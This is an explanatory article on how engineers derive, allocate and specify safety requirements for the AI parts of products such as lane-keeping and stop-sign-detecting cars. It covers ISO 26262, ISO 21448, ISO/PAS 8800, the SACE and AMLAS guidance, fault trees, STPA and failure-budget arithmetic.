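# Safety requirements for the separate parts of AI-enabled products: how they are derived, allocated and specified

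## Products built from separate parts, and the terms needed

A car that uses a camera to stay in its lane is one product made of several parts, usually from different firms. The manufacturer, which assembles the car, is responsible for the safety of the whole car, so it must tell each supplier what the supplier's part must do, how reliably, and in what conditions. Engineers have worked out such safety requirements for brakes, wiring and ordinary software for decades. This is harder for parts that use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly because a trained part learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody has written that behaviour down.

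Lane keeping uses several parts in sequence. A camera behind the windscreen takes about thirty pictures a second. A lane detector, which is a trained neural network, locates the painted lines in each picture. A tracker, which is an ordinary program, combines these successive positions with the car's speed and turning rate to estimate where the lane runs and how far the car has drifted. The steering system then turns the wheels slightly to correct the drift. The camera might come from an optics firm, the detector from a software company, the tracker from the carmaker's own engineers and the steering from a specialist in steering gear. Another supplier, easily overlooked, is the labelling firm, which pays people to mark the painted lines in a very large number of road pictures so that the software company can train the detector on them. The detector's behaviour depends on these labelled pictures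 even though they are not stored in the car.

Many other machines are built in much the same way. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a typical autonomous machine as a combination of sensors, decision and control logic, communications, and actuators (devices that move something).

### Two senses of "constituent system"

A constituent system, or "part" for short, is a separately developed piece of a larger product. The camera, the lane detector, the tracker and the steering are constituent systems of the car. A part's encompassing system is the larger system it works in. The lane detector's encompassing system is the lane-keeping function, and the lane-keeping function's encompassing system is the car.

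In systems-of-systems engineering, the study of large arrangements that no single owner controls, the same term has a stricter meaning. Each constituent has to be useful by itself, and its owner has to run and manage it independently of the others. For example, a convoy might consist of trucks that follow one another closely by radio, each from a different maker and owned by a different haulage company. Every truck can leave the convoy and still deliver its load, and every owner can change its truck's software without asking the rest. The lane detector meets neither condition, because it has no use outside a vehicle and the carmaker decides which version to install.

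The difference affects who can set requirements. A carmaker can set a limit on harm for the whole car and divide it among the parts. Nobody in the convoy has that authority, so the owners have to negotiate. The broad sense is the useful one for cars, aircraft and medical devices with one responsible manufacturer.

### From a hazard to an argument for safety

A hazard is a state or behaviour of the product that can lead to harm in some circumstances. For lane keeping, one hazard is that the car steers out of its lane at speed when the driver does not expect it. This may hurt nobody on an empty road, but it may kill someone if a lorry is alongside. A lane line drawn in the wrong place on a camera image is not a hazard, because it cannot hurt anyone until the steering acts on it. Hazards therefore belong to the whole product, and analysing them is outside the scope of *Road vehicles — Safety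 and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), also known as ISO/PAS 8800. It takes the analysis of the vehicle as given and offers a method for deriving requirements on the AI parts from that analysis.

A safety requirement is a condition that a product or part must meet so that the risk from a hazard stays acceptable. A requirement for the whole car might be that lane keeping must never push the car across a line without warning the driver. A requirement for the tracker might be that it must report "lane lost" within half a second after the detector's outputs stop agreeing with each other. The half-second limit is invented, but the length of the delay matters because a car at 108 km/h travels 15 metres in that time.

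An integrity level is a grade that sets how rigorously engineers must develop a part, based on the harm its failure could cause. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, has four levels, from A (least strict) to D (most strict). The grade depends on how bad the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and how easily the driver can keep control. If a carmaker limits the steering motor's force so that any driver can overcome it, lane keeping may therefore get a lower grade. The standard also has rules for splitting a grade between redundant parts.

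A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful failure, per hour, per flight or per demand. For grade D, ISO 26262 offers a target of less than 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous failures caused by random hardware faults. A million cars each driven 400 hours a year total 4 × 10⁸ hours, so a fleet exactly at that limit would have about four such failures a year. The target covers only these hardware failures, so it does not limit how often a detector mistakes a shadow for a painted line.

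The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the product is meant to work. For this car, it might be motorways in daylight and dry weather, at speeds between 60 and 130 km/h. Any safety claim holds only inside that domain, so ideally the car can detect when it has left it. The National Academies point out that this is harder than it sounds. Satellite positioning can establish that the car is on a motorway, but detecting fog may require another camera-based model, which will make its own errors.

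An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product or part is acceptably safe. Its top claim might be that lane keeping is acceptably safe on dry motorways by day. Narrower claims would support it, such as one about how often the detector misses a line. Those claims would in turn need test results and reasons to think that the test pictures resemble the roads where people will drive. Showing that resemblance is usually the hardest step. Assurance cases are important for AI parts because ISO concluded that it could not give detailed requirements for such parts, because the uses of AI are too varied and the techniques change too fast. ISO/PAS 8800 instead sets out principles for building an argument specific to each project, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement than a checklist would.

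### Broken, wrongly built, or not good enough

Suppose the car drifts over the left-hand line at 110 km/h. Three quite different kinds of cause could lie behind it.

The camera's memory chip may have failed. This is a random hardware failure, in which a physical component wears out or suffers damage. Nobody can predict when it will happen, but engineers can estimate the rate from experience with similar components. A second, independent camera helps because two chips seldom fail in the same minute.

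The tracker may instead contain a programming mistake, such as reading a speed in miles per hour as kilometres per hour. The standards call a design fault like this a "systematic fault". It is in every copy of the product from the first day and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Adding a second copy of the same tracker does not help, because it contains the same mistake.

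A detector can also be wrong when every component is sound and every program runs as its author intended. For example, low sun on a wet road can make a strip of tar shine like paint, and the detector reports it as a lane line. This is a functional insufficiency, a shortfall in what a part can do even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, distinguishes insufficiencies of performance, like the misread tar, from insufficiencies of specification, where the people who defined the function left something out. If nobody decided what the car should do where yellow roadworks lines cross the white ones, the specification is insufficient, however good the detector is. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "triggering conditions" for the circumstances that turn an insufficiency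 into dangerous behaviour. In the tar example, the triggering condition is low sun on wet tar.

Among the road-vehicle standards, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a dead camera, whether they come from random hardware failures or design faults. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft volume of the next edition of ISO 26262, expressly excludes "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when they have no fault. ISO 21448 covers this performance, including cases such as a working camera dazzled by light, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

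This division is less clear for learned components. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from a trained model, together with the processing around that model. Suppose the labelling firm marked the kerb as a lane line in a few thousand pictures, and the detector now makes the same mistake on the road. This could fairly be called a design fault, because someone made a mistake during development, or a functional insufficiency, because the detector performs poorly on roads with kerbs. ISO/PAS 8800 avoids the problem because its scope, as ISO states it, includes insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements.

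Not every AI part needs all three standards. Skoglund and colleagues studied a trained model that estimates how much charge remains in an electric car's battery. A bad estimate can cause the battery to overcharge and, at worst, to heat itself uncontrollably. Because the model doesn't depend on a complex sensor such as a camera or radar, they judged ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient. They also describe how these two standards divide the learned component, which ISO/PAS 8800 calls an AI system. The trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional code that prepares its inputs or processes its outputs stays under ISO 26262. In the lane-keeping car, ISO 26262 would therefore cover the routine that crops and brightens each picture, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that finds the lines.

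### What training a model means

The lane detector is a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers. These numbers start out random, so the output is nonsense at first. The developer feeds in a labelled picture, measures how far the detector's lines lie from the ones a person drew, and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A computer repeats this many times over the whole collection of pictures, until the average error stops falling. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's nuclear regulator, calls this supervised learning, because each example comes with the expected output. Developers keep some pictures aside to check progress during training, and they should measure the result on a completely independent set, the test data.

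The numbers then usually stay fixed, and every car gets the same detector. Some systems keep learning in use. Adelard mostly leaves these out, arguing that someone would have to show in advance that every possible later change was safe, which is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

A programmer writes the tracker's code to meet a requirement, and a reviewer can point to the lines that meet it. The detector has no such lines. No one programmed a definition of a lane marking into it; it relies on numbers that gave small errors on the pictures used to train it. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

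The training data in effect serve as a specification, and the National Academies stress that this specification will always be incomplete. Even a small colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds 921,600 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible pictures has more than two million digits. Almost all of them are meaningless noise, but the ones a car could encounter still vastly outnumber any collection. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that a picture between two training pictures should get an output between theirs. This is often true but not guaranteed, and for some learning methods the assumption is hard to satisfy.

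Training causes two further weaknesses. It reduces the average error, so rare situations count for little. If one training picture in a thousand shows yellow roadworks lines, a detector that gets all of those wrong and everything else right is still 99.9% accurate. Training also picks up any pattern that reduces the error, whether or not the pattern makes sense. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely heavily on snow in the background. Reading the design would not have revealed this reliance, because no one had written a rule about snow.

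This is the main practical difficulty for safety engineers. To analyse the hazards of a conventional part, they work out how it could depart from its intended behaviour, so they need a statement of that behaviour first. Adelard advises analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI component itself. This seems right for the lane detector, because the carmaker can say quite precisely how the car must never steer long before anyone can say what the detector should output for every picture.

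### The main standards in December 2026

The labels on these documents indicate how much force they have. A full ISO standard contains requirements that a firm can claim to meet. A publicly available specification (PAS) is an interim document that can be produced more quickly, and a technical report (TR) only provides information. Aviation uses "aerospace recommended practices" (ARPs), which are formally voluntary, though manufacturers rely heavily on them to satisfy regulators.

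Successors to two of the AI documents are already under way. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will be the first in a series of full standards to follow ISO/PAS 8800, and will cover vocabulary and concepts. Outside the car industry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Its successor, TS 22440, is to turn that survey into requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, this is needed because existing cross-industry safety standards do not deal comprehensively with AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* will supply the worked examples.

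In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard for learned components, ARP6983/ED-324. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, explained that the first issue would cover only supervised learning done before the product enters service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target date for the first issue. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a later date, and lists supporting papers on use cases and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as due in June 2027.

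| Document | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles: hazards from malfunctioning electronics | 2018 edition current; ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of a new part 8 on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles: hazards from functional insufficiencies, where safety depends on sensing the surroundings | 2022 edition current; ISO has had a working draft of the next under study since 3 July 2026 |
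| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles: AI parts, as an extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Published December 2024, due for revision; ISO registered part 1 of the successor on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | All sectors: AI and functional safety, information only | Published January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | All sectors: successor to TR 5469, with requirements | Comments to ISO/IEC on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
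| ARP4754B | Aircraft: development of the aircraft and its systems, including how requirements pass down to parts | Published December 2023 |
| ARP4761A | Aircraft: methods of safety assessment | Published December 2023 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Aircraft: learned components | Draft; EUROCAE has a target date of 31 December 2026 |

An aircraft maker therefore has settled methods for the aircraft as a whole but only a draft for its learned parts. For medical devices, ISO (2026) published guidance in June 2026 on applying its medical risk-management standard to machine learning. The guidance does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

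New editions of safety standards take effect slowly. The draft of the next edition of ISO 26262 exempts systems already in production or under development when it is published, and applies to older designs mainly when someone alters them. A lane-keeping system that a carmaker began developing in 2025 could stay on sale for years under the 2018 edition.

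## From a hazard in the product to a requirement on one part

To derive a safety requirement for one part, engineers start with the hazards of the whole product. They decide how much risk from each hazard is tolerable and work out how each part could contribute to that hazard. They then write down what the part must do to keep its contribution acceptably small, and explain why meeting this requirement would be enough. Engineers can easily skip the explanation because the requirement looks finished without it.

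*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a guide for BSI, describes a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. This example shows most of the difficulties. A camera sends pictures to a trained detector, which draws a box around each road sign and labels its type. A database combines the detector's results over time with those from other sensors, and a planner uses the database to decide when to brake.

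### Finding the hazards and setting a limit

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), published by the University of York, covers machines that make decisions without direct human control. Engineers using it search for hazards one decision at a time. For each decision, they list the true state of the world, the state recorded inside the machine and the machine's options, then work out what each combination leads to. The guidance's worked example is a robot with an object in its path. The following table applies the same method to the stop sign.

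| Is there a stop sign? | Is it in the car's database? | What the car does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Stops | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Drives on | May hit crossing traffic |
| Yes | No | Drives on | May hit crossing traffic |
| No | Yes | Stops | The car behind may run into it |
| No | No | Drives on | Safe |

The car can drive past a real stop sign because the detector missed it or because the planner ignored it. Under SACE, both would count as the same hazardous scenario, because a scenario consists only of the state of the world and the decision. What the machine recorded about the world is a possible cause of the scenario. For a similar reason, Hawkins and colleagues want the first safety requirements to describe behaviour visible from outside the machine, such as "The car shall stop at every stop sign". A requirement on the detector can be written only once the design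 includes a detector.

The table also shows that an unnecessary stop is hazardous. Making the detector report signs more readily would increase this hazard while reducing the other.

Someone then has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and SACE takes this decision as given. To show how difficult the decision is, it cites a UK Law Commission consultation that asked whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, or safer than the average driver. None of the three options won a majority. York's companion guidance for learned components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), suggests looking for a limit in existing systems, existing standards and the views of people who know the setting well. For stop signs, *Safety Assurance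 of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) suggests a comparison with a careful and competent driver, which would give a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles.

### Two ways of tracing a hazard to the parts

Fault tree analysis starts with the unwanted event and works backwards through its causes. It joins causes with "or" where any one is enough and with "and" where all are needed. Suppose the car also has a map of known stop signs, and the planner brakes if either the map or the detector shows one. The car then drives past a sign if the brakes do not respond, *or* if the detector misses the sign *and* the map lacks it.

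Suppose, using invented numbers, that the brakes fail to respond at one sign in 10 million, the detector misses one in 1,000 and the map lacks one in 500. The detector and the map fail together at one sign in 500,000, so the total is about 2.1 failures per million signs. Halving the detector's miss rate would cut the total to 1.1, while halving the brakes' failure rate would cut it only to 2.05. A tree like this shows where improvement would help most and is the usual starting point for splitting a failure budget among the parts.

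The multiplication assumes that the detector's misses are independent of the map's gaps. But a temporary sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and also look unlike the signs in the training pictures. If one sign in 10,000 is like this, and both the detector and the map miss it, such signs alone cause 100 failures per million signs, almost fifty times the calculated total.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control. The engineers draw who commands what, and what information comes back. For each command they ask what would happen if the controller:

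- did not give it when it was necessary
- gave it when it was harmful
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stopped it too soon or kept it up too long.

The brake command can stop too soon even when no part has broken and the detector has made no mistake. For example, the planner starts to brake for a stop sign 60 metres ahead. A parked lorry then hides the sign, and the detector correctly reports that no sign is visible. The database has limited room and has to discard some objects, as Hawkins notes, so it drops the sign, and the planner releases the brakes. The remedy is to require the database to keep every stop sign until the car has passed it.

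An engineer could put this sequence into a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, and a tree built only from the failures of individual parts would leave it out. STPA's questions make the sequence easier to find, but STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot be used to determine whether a detector that misses one sign in 1,000 is good enough. The two methods therefore complement each other fairly well. ISO includes an STPA example in an annex to ISO/PAS 8800, and *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) combines STPA with AMLAS for naval camera systems.

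### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

Neither method proves that the resulting requirement is strong enough. In the 1990s two software researchers, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, set out what such a proof would need. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes a requirement *R*, a condition that people want to hold in the world; an environment assertion *E*, which is true of the world whatever the machine does; and a specification *S*, which describes what the machine must do at its boundary with the world. The derivation succeeds if

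*E*, *S* ⊢ *R*

The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows logically from *E* and *S* alone. Any fact about the world that the argument relies on therefore belongs in *E*, where somebody can check it.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the example of a zoo turnstile. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The computer that runs the turnstile cannot sense a visitor entering or make anyone pay, but it can sense coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can operate a lock. A visitor has to push the barrier before entering, and nobody can push it while it is locked. The engineers can therefore replace the requirement about entries with a specification for the lock, roughly "keep the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins". This also assumes that the lock closes before the next visitor can push.

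Under their rules, a specification mentions only things that the machine shares with its surroundings, constrains only what the machine controls, and depends only on what has already happened. If the machine is a detector, its surroundings include the rest of the car. "The car shall stop at every stop sign" is therefore not a specification for the detector, which receives pixels, outputs boxes and does not control the brakes. To derive a detector specification from this requirement, the engineers need assumptions about the sign (it is visible from far enough away), the planner (it brakes after a certain number of detections) and the brakes (they slow the car at a known rate). Safety contracts record such assumptions formally.

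A part can meet its specification and still not satisfy the requirement if the specification relies on a false assumption. *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* (Atlee, Berry and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Lufthansa Flight 2904, an Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, killing two people. In its simplified version, the requirement is that reverse thrust, which helps to slow the aircraft, is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. The specification makes it available exactly when a wheel sensor gives pulses. This works if the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and the sensor gives pulses exactly when they turn. But the runway was wet and the tyres slid on the water, so the aircraft was moving while its wheels were hardly turning, and meeting the specification no longer satisfied the requirement. The real aircraft's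 logic was more complicated and also used the weight on the landing gear, but it relied on a similar assumption about how a landed aircraft behaves.

A learned component can also meet its requirement while the system fails to meet its own. The ACTIONS demonstrator project's *Defining understanding requirements* covers a satellite that uses a trained model to spot wildfires. The system has to locate a fire to within 200 metres. One pixel covers 30 metres of ground, so the project required every point that the model marks as fire to lie less than 6 pixels, or 180 metres, outside the real fire. That leaves only 20 metres to spare. One of the project's stated assumptions is that the image data match the expected location on the ground. If a pointing error on the satellite shifts the image by one pixel, the reported position could be almost 210 metres out, even though the model has met its requirement.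 Tests on labelled images would not reveal this, because the labels shift with the image.

Assumptions can also become false. Jackson notes that *E* must describe the world as it will be once the machine is in use, and that traffic patterns and human habits are hard to predict.

### Why a trace link is not a justification

Large projects record which higher-level requirement each lower-level one came from. When something changes, these trace links show what else the change might affect. But a link only records that two requirements are related, so even a weak requirement can be correctly linked.

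Stage four of SACE covers this step. At each level of the design, the engineers have to check that meeting the new requirements would satisfy each requirement from the level above. Hawkins and colleagues say that the engineers also have to explain why the relationship between the two levels is sufficient, not just state that it exists. This is difficult partly because a high-level requirement always leaves some things implicit, and some of the missing detail depends on design decisions that nobody has made yet.

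Jackson discusses an accident that illustrates the problem. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. A trace link from the indicator to the requirement "show whether the valve is shut" would have been correct, because that was the indicator's purpose. Justifying the claim that the indicator met this requirement would have meant assuming that the valve always follows the current, and a reviewer could have questioned that assumption. Jackson emphasises a slightly different point, that the lack of a precise definition of "valve shut" made the mistake easy.

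For learned components, AMLAS turns the requirements on the part into requirements on the model. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from the part and what they can write down and test. In one of their examples, a detector 50 metres from a crossing has to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing "in their correct position". For the model, this becomes a requirement that no bounding box it draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

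The link between these two requirements is obvious, but AMLAS does not explain the 10% limit. If the planner judged distance from the height of the box, a box 10% too tall would make a pedestrian at 50 metres seem to be at about 45. Whether that is safe depends on the planner. The rule covers only the boxes the detector produces, so a detector that produced none would satisfy it. AMLAS gives other example requirements, including one to identify people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, which also has to be justified.

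AMLAS suggests checking such translations by expert review or by simulating a system that meets the requirements. Simulation probably reveals more than review if the simulated detector only just meets its requirement. If a car with the worst permitted detector still stops in time, the requirement is strong enough for the simulated situations. Simulating a detector that comfortably exceeds the requirement would show much less about whether the requirement is strong enough.

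*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) concludes that SACE and AMLAS lack detailed guidance on how to write clear safety requirements for learned components, assess them, or demonstrate their traceability. Hawkins is criticising his own work here, since he co-wrote both frameworks.

### Deriving requirements under ISO/PAS 8800

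ISO/PAS 8800 applies once the vehicle's engineers have given the AI system its safety requirements. According to Hawkins's summary, the developers first define the input space, which is the range of inputs the system has to handle. This includes conditions in the world, such as fog or road type, and the form of the data, such as image size and resolution.

The developers then refine the requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 calls for each refined requirement to have a source. The source may be a vehicle-level requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or something that could cause or trigger a functional insufficiency. For example, a requirement about glare may come from the discovery that low sun interferes with the detector. The developers must also justify the refined requirements as reasonable ways to achieve the vehicle-level ones or to prevent or mitigate the insufficiencies.

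The stop-sign guide begins with an analysis of how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. Dividing by the number of signs that the car will meet gives a permitted chance of missing any one sign. The camera takes many pictures of each sign, so the system architect decides how many detections the planner needs before it brakes. The car's top speed and its worst braking performance determine how far away detection has to start. Three requirements on the detector follow:

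- It must detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

### Checking the stop-sign figures

A reader cannot recompute the 95% because the guide does not give the permitted number of misses, the number of signs per 1,000 miles, the frame rate or the number of detections the planner needs. This does no harm in the guide, which is meant only to illustrate the process, but a supplier who received the requirement in this form could not tell whether a detector that achieved 94% would be slightly worse or dangerous.

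Even with those numbers, the 95% success rate per picture would not determine how many signs the car misses. Suppose there are 500 stop signs per 1,000 miles, the detector gets 20 useful pictures of each, and the planner brakes after 10 detections. If each picture has an independent 5% chance of a miss, the planner will get fewer than 10 detections for about one sign in two billion. Now suppose instead that the detector finds 19 of every 20 signs in every picture but never finds the other one, perhaps because its paint has faded. The detector still succeeds in 95% of pictures, but the car fails to brake for 25 signs in every 1,000 miles.

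Whether the requirement rules out this second detector depends on its wording. Hawkins's version says "stop signs", so a supplier could fairly read it as requiring an average over all signs. Paterson and colleagues use the same example but require the detection of "any stop sign" in 95% of frames, which suggests that the detector has to reach 95% on each sign separately.

The 80 metres also depends on unstated figures, but here one can work backwards. If the planner takes one second to decide and the car then slows by 2 metres per second every second, a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h) covers 16 metres before it brakes and 64 while braking, exactly 80 in total. At 97 km/h, the usual limit on rural single-carriageway roads in Britain, it would need about 207 metres. The 80 metres might therefore be enough for a car in town but far too short for the same car on a rural road.

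The false-detection requirement is ambiguous. It probably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames. Taken literally, it could forbid only false detections reported with more than 99% confidence and allow any number at 98%. It could even mean that the chance of a false detection must not exceed 99%, which is almost no limit. Paterson and colleagues word it much more clearly, requiring that the probability of identifying a sign that is not there "shall be less than 1% in each frame".

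That version is clear but not strict. At 30 frames a second, a detector just inside the limit could produce almost 1,080 false detections an hour. The car would be safe only if the planner ignored isolated detections, and the example includes no requirement that it do so.

The guide gives no calculation for the 1.2 metres either. It then turns the three requirements into one for the model, a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes match the true ones. In Jackson's terms, this specification does not imply the 95% requirement, because a detector can meet it while missing twice as many signs as that requirement allows. For example, a detector scores 0.90 if it finds 90% of the signs in the test pictures, boxes them perfectly and reports no false ones.

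The proposed check on the required score of 0.90 would not reveal this. Hawkins and Paterson and colleagues both suggest showing that any box inaccurate enough to fail the score also exceeds the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that the score is no stricter than necessary. To show that it is strict enough, they would need to establish the converse, that a detector which places signs more than 1.2 metres out always fails the score. An average is poorly suited to that because a few badly misplaced signs hardly change it.

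### Reporting problems upwards

Sometimes the developers of a learned component cannot meet the requirement they were given. ISO/PAS 8800 requires them to identify where the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them in only part of the input space, and to report this to the developers of the encompassing system. They must also report known weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, so that others can design protection.

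In the stop-sign guide's fog example, the model had to keep the score of 0.90 in every level of fog from "none" to "high". In tests with artificial haze, the chosen model did so only up to a haze setting of 0.5. Hawkins notes that such a finding may lead to more data, a different design or a renegotiated requirement under which the car has to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

The value "0.5" is a setting in an image-processing program, so someone would have to translate it into a distance before the carmaker could use it. If the detector worked reliably only within 50 metres in thick fog, the car could stop in time from speeds up to about 44 km/h, based on the braking figures above. The carmaker could reduce the car's speed in such fog, provided that the car can measure visibility, or exclude thick fog from the operational design domain. SACE calls a temporary restriction like this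 a "reduced operating domain" and gives the example of a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and continues slowly to a safe place.

Bought-in parts often cause the same difficulty. Hawkins and colleagues describe a ready-made component, such as a sensor, that cannot fully meet the requirement derived for it. The manufacturer may then add another component to compensate and rewrite the requirements on both. According to AMLAS, analysis of the model's outputs is also expected to reveal new kinds of failure, which may change a hazard's risk rating at the vehicle level. Trace links show which other requirements relied on a changed figure. If the detector's range falls from 80 metres to 50, for example, the engineers also have to check the planner and the brakes again.

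## Dividing risk and rigour among the parts

Once a manufacturer knows what each part must do, it has to decide how often the part may fail and how carefully the supplier must develop it. It sets the first by giving the part a share of the permitted failure probability, such as one missed stop sign in 1,000, and the second by giving it an integrity level, which determines how much reviewing, testing and documentation the supplier has to do. A part can have either one without the other.

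### Why aviation gave software a level but no failure budget

Aircraft engineers divide a quantitative safety objective among hardware parts only, as Pai explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). Software instead gets a development assurance level, the aviation term for an integrity level. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E, the reverse of the order used for cars. By design, the software guidelines use no failure probabilities and focus on a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. This makes sense for an ordinary program like the lane tracker, because programmers can usually remove the mistakes they find and aim to remove them all.

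A learned component always has some errors left. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first car that lets the driver look away from the road, which it does only in motorway traffic jams. Its example is a requirement to detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. No current perception system can do this every time, so enough testing will always turn up violations. A process that must remove every known error therefore never finishes, and someone has to decide how many errors are acceptable. Pai expects aviation regulators to require both a level of rigour and a share of the failure probability for learned components.

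A failure probability may seem an odd thing to give a trained model, since a model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same picture. The randomness comes from the pictures that the world happens to supply. Pai defines the probability of failure as

P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs *x*, 1(*x*) equals 1 if the model gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(*x*) is how often *x* occurs in use. The figure therefore belongs to a model and a set of conditions together. Suppose a detector misses one sign in 1,000 on clear roads and one in 50 in snow. If 1% of its signs are in snow, it misses about 1.2 per 1,000. If 30% are, it misses 6.7, and a supplier who met the budget in Spain would exceed it in Norway without changing anything.

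Such a probability is hard to measure well enough. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of learned components.

### Adding and multiplying

Parts are in series when the failure of any one of them makes the product fail. If their failure probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and they fail independently, the product's is

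1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ) ≈ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

The approximation is good when the probabilities are small. Adding them never underestimates the total, even when the parts are dependent because they share a weakness.

Suppose a carmaker tolerates ten dangerous lane departures per million hours. If the camera hardware causes 0.2 of these and the steering 0.1, the lane detector may cause 9.7. An equal split would allow each part about 3.3, which would cut the detector's allowance to about a third and give the camera and steering more than they need. The tracker has no share because it is ordinary software. The calculation therefore treats its failure rate as zero, and the carmaker relies on the tracker's integrity level to keep the actual rate close to that.

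Pai's example is a system that warns pilots who taxi towards a no-entry sign. Losing the warning has only minor effects, because the pilots should be watching for the sign anyway, so the limit is one loss per 1,000 flight hours. Over an average flight of four hours, this allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻³. A fault tree allocates a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴, to the learned component missing a sign. Pai halves that to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign because there are two such signs per flight on average.

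Redundant parts, often called channels, do the same job side by side, and the product fails only if all of them fail. If the channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million.

Multiplying failure probabilities also appears to save a great deal of testing. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Adjusted for the small sample, their estimated miss probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that two or more miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

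Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for dependent performance. The assumption can fail here, as it did for the stop-sign detector and the map, and testing may not reveal this. If one pedestrian in 10,000 were invisible to all three sensors, about nine times as many as calculated, a test with 1,000 encounters would still have about a 90% chance of including no such pedestrian.

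### Splitting an integrity level

ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer replace one strict requirement with two less strict ones on redundant parts, which the standard calls decomposition. Two parts developed to level B may together meet a level D requirement if each could satisfy it alone and the two are sufficiently independent. The permitted splits can be remembered by counting A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. The two parts' levels must add up to the original one, so a C part and an A part may also meet a D requirement together.

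Independence here means that no single cause can make both parts fail and that a failure in one cannot spread to the other. The analysis that shows this, the testing of the two parts together and the target for random hardware failures all stay at level D. The standard relaxes the requirements for work inside each part, on the reasoning that two teams are unlikely to make mistakes that coincide.

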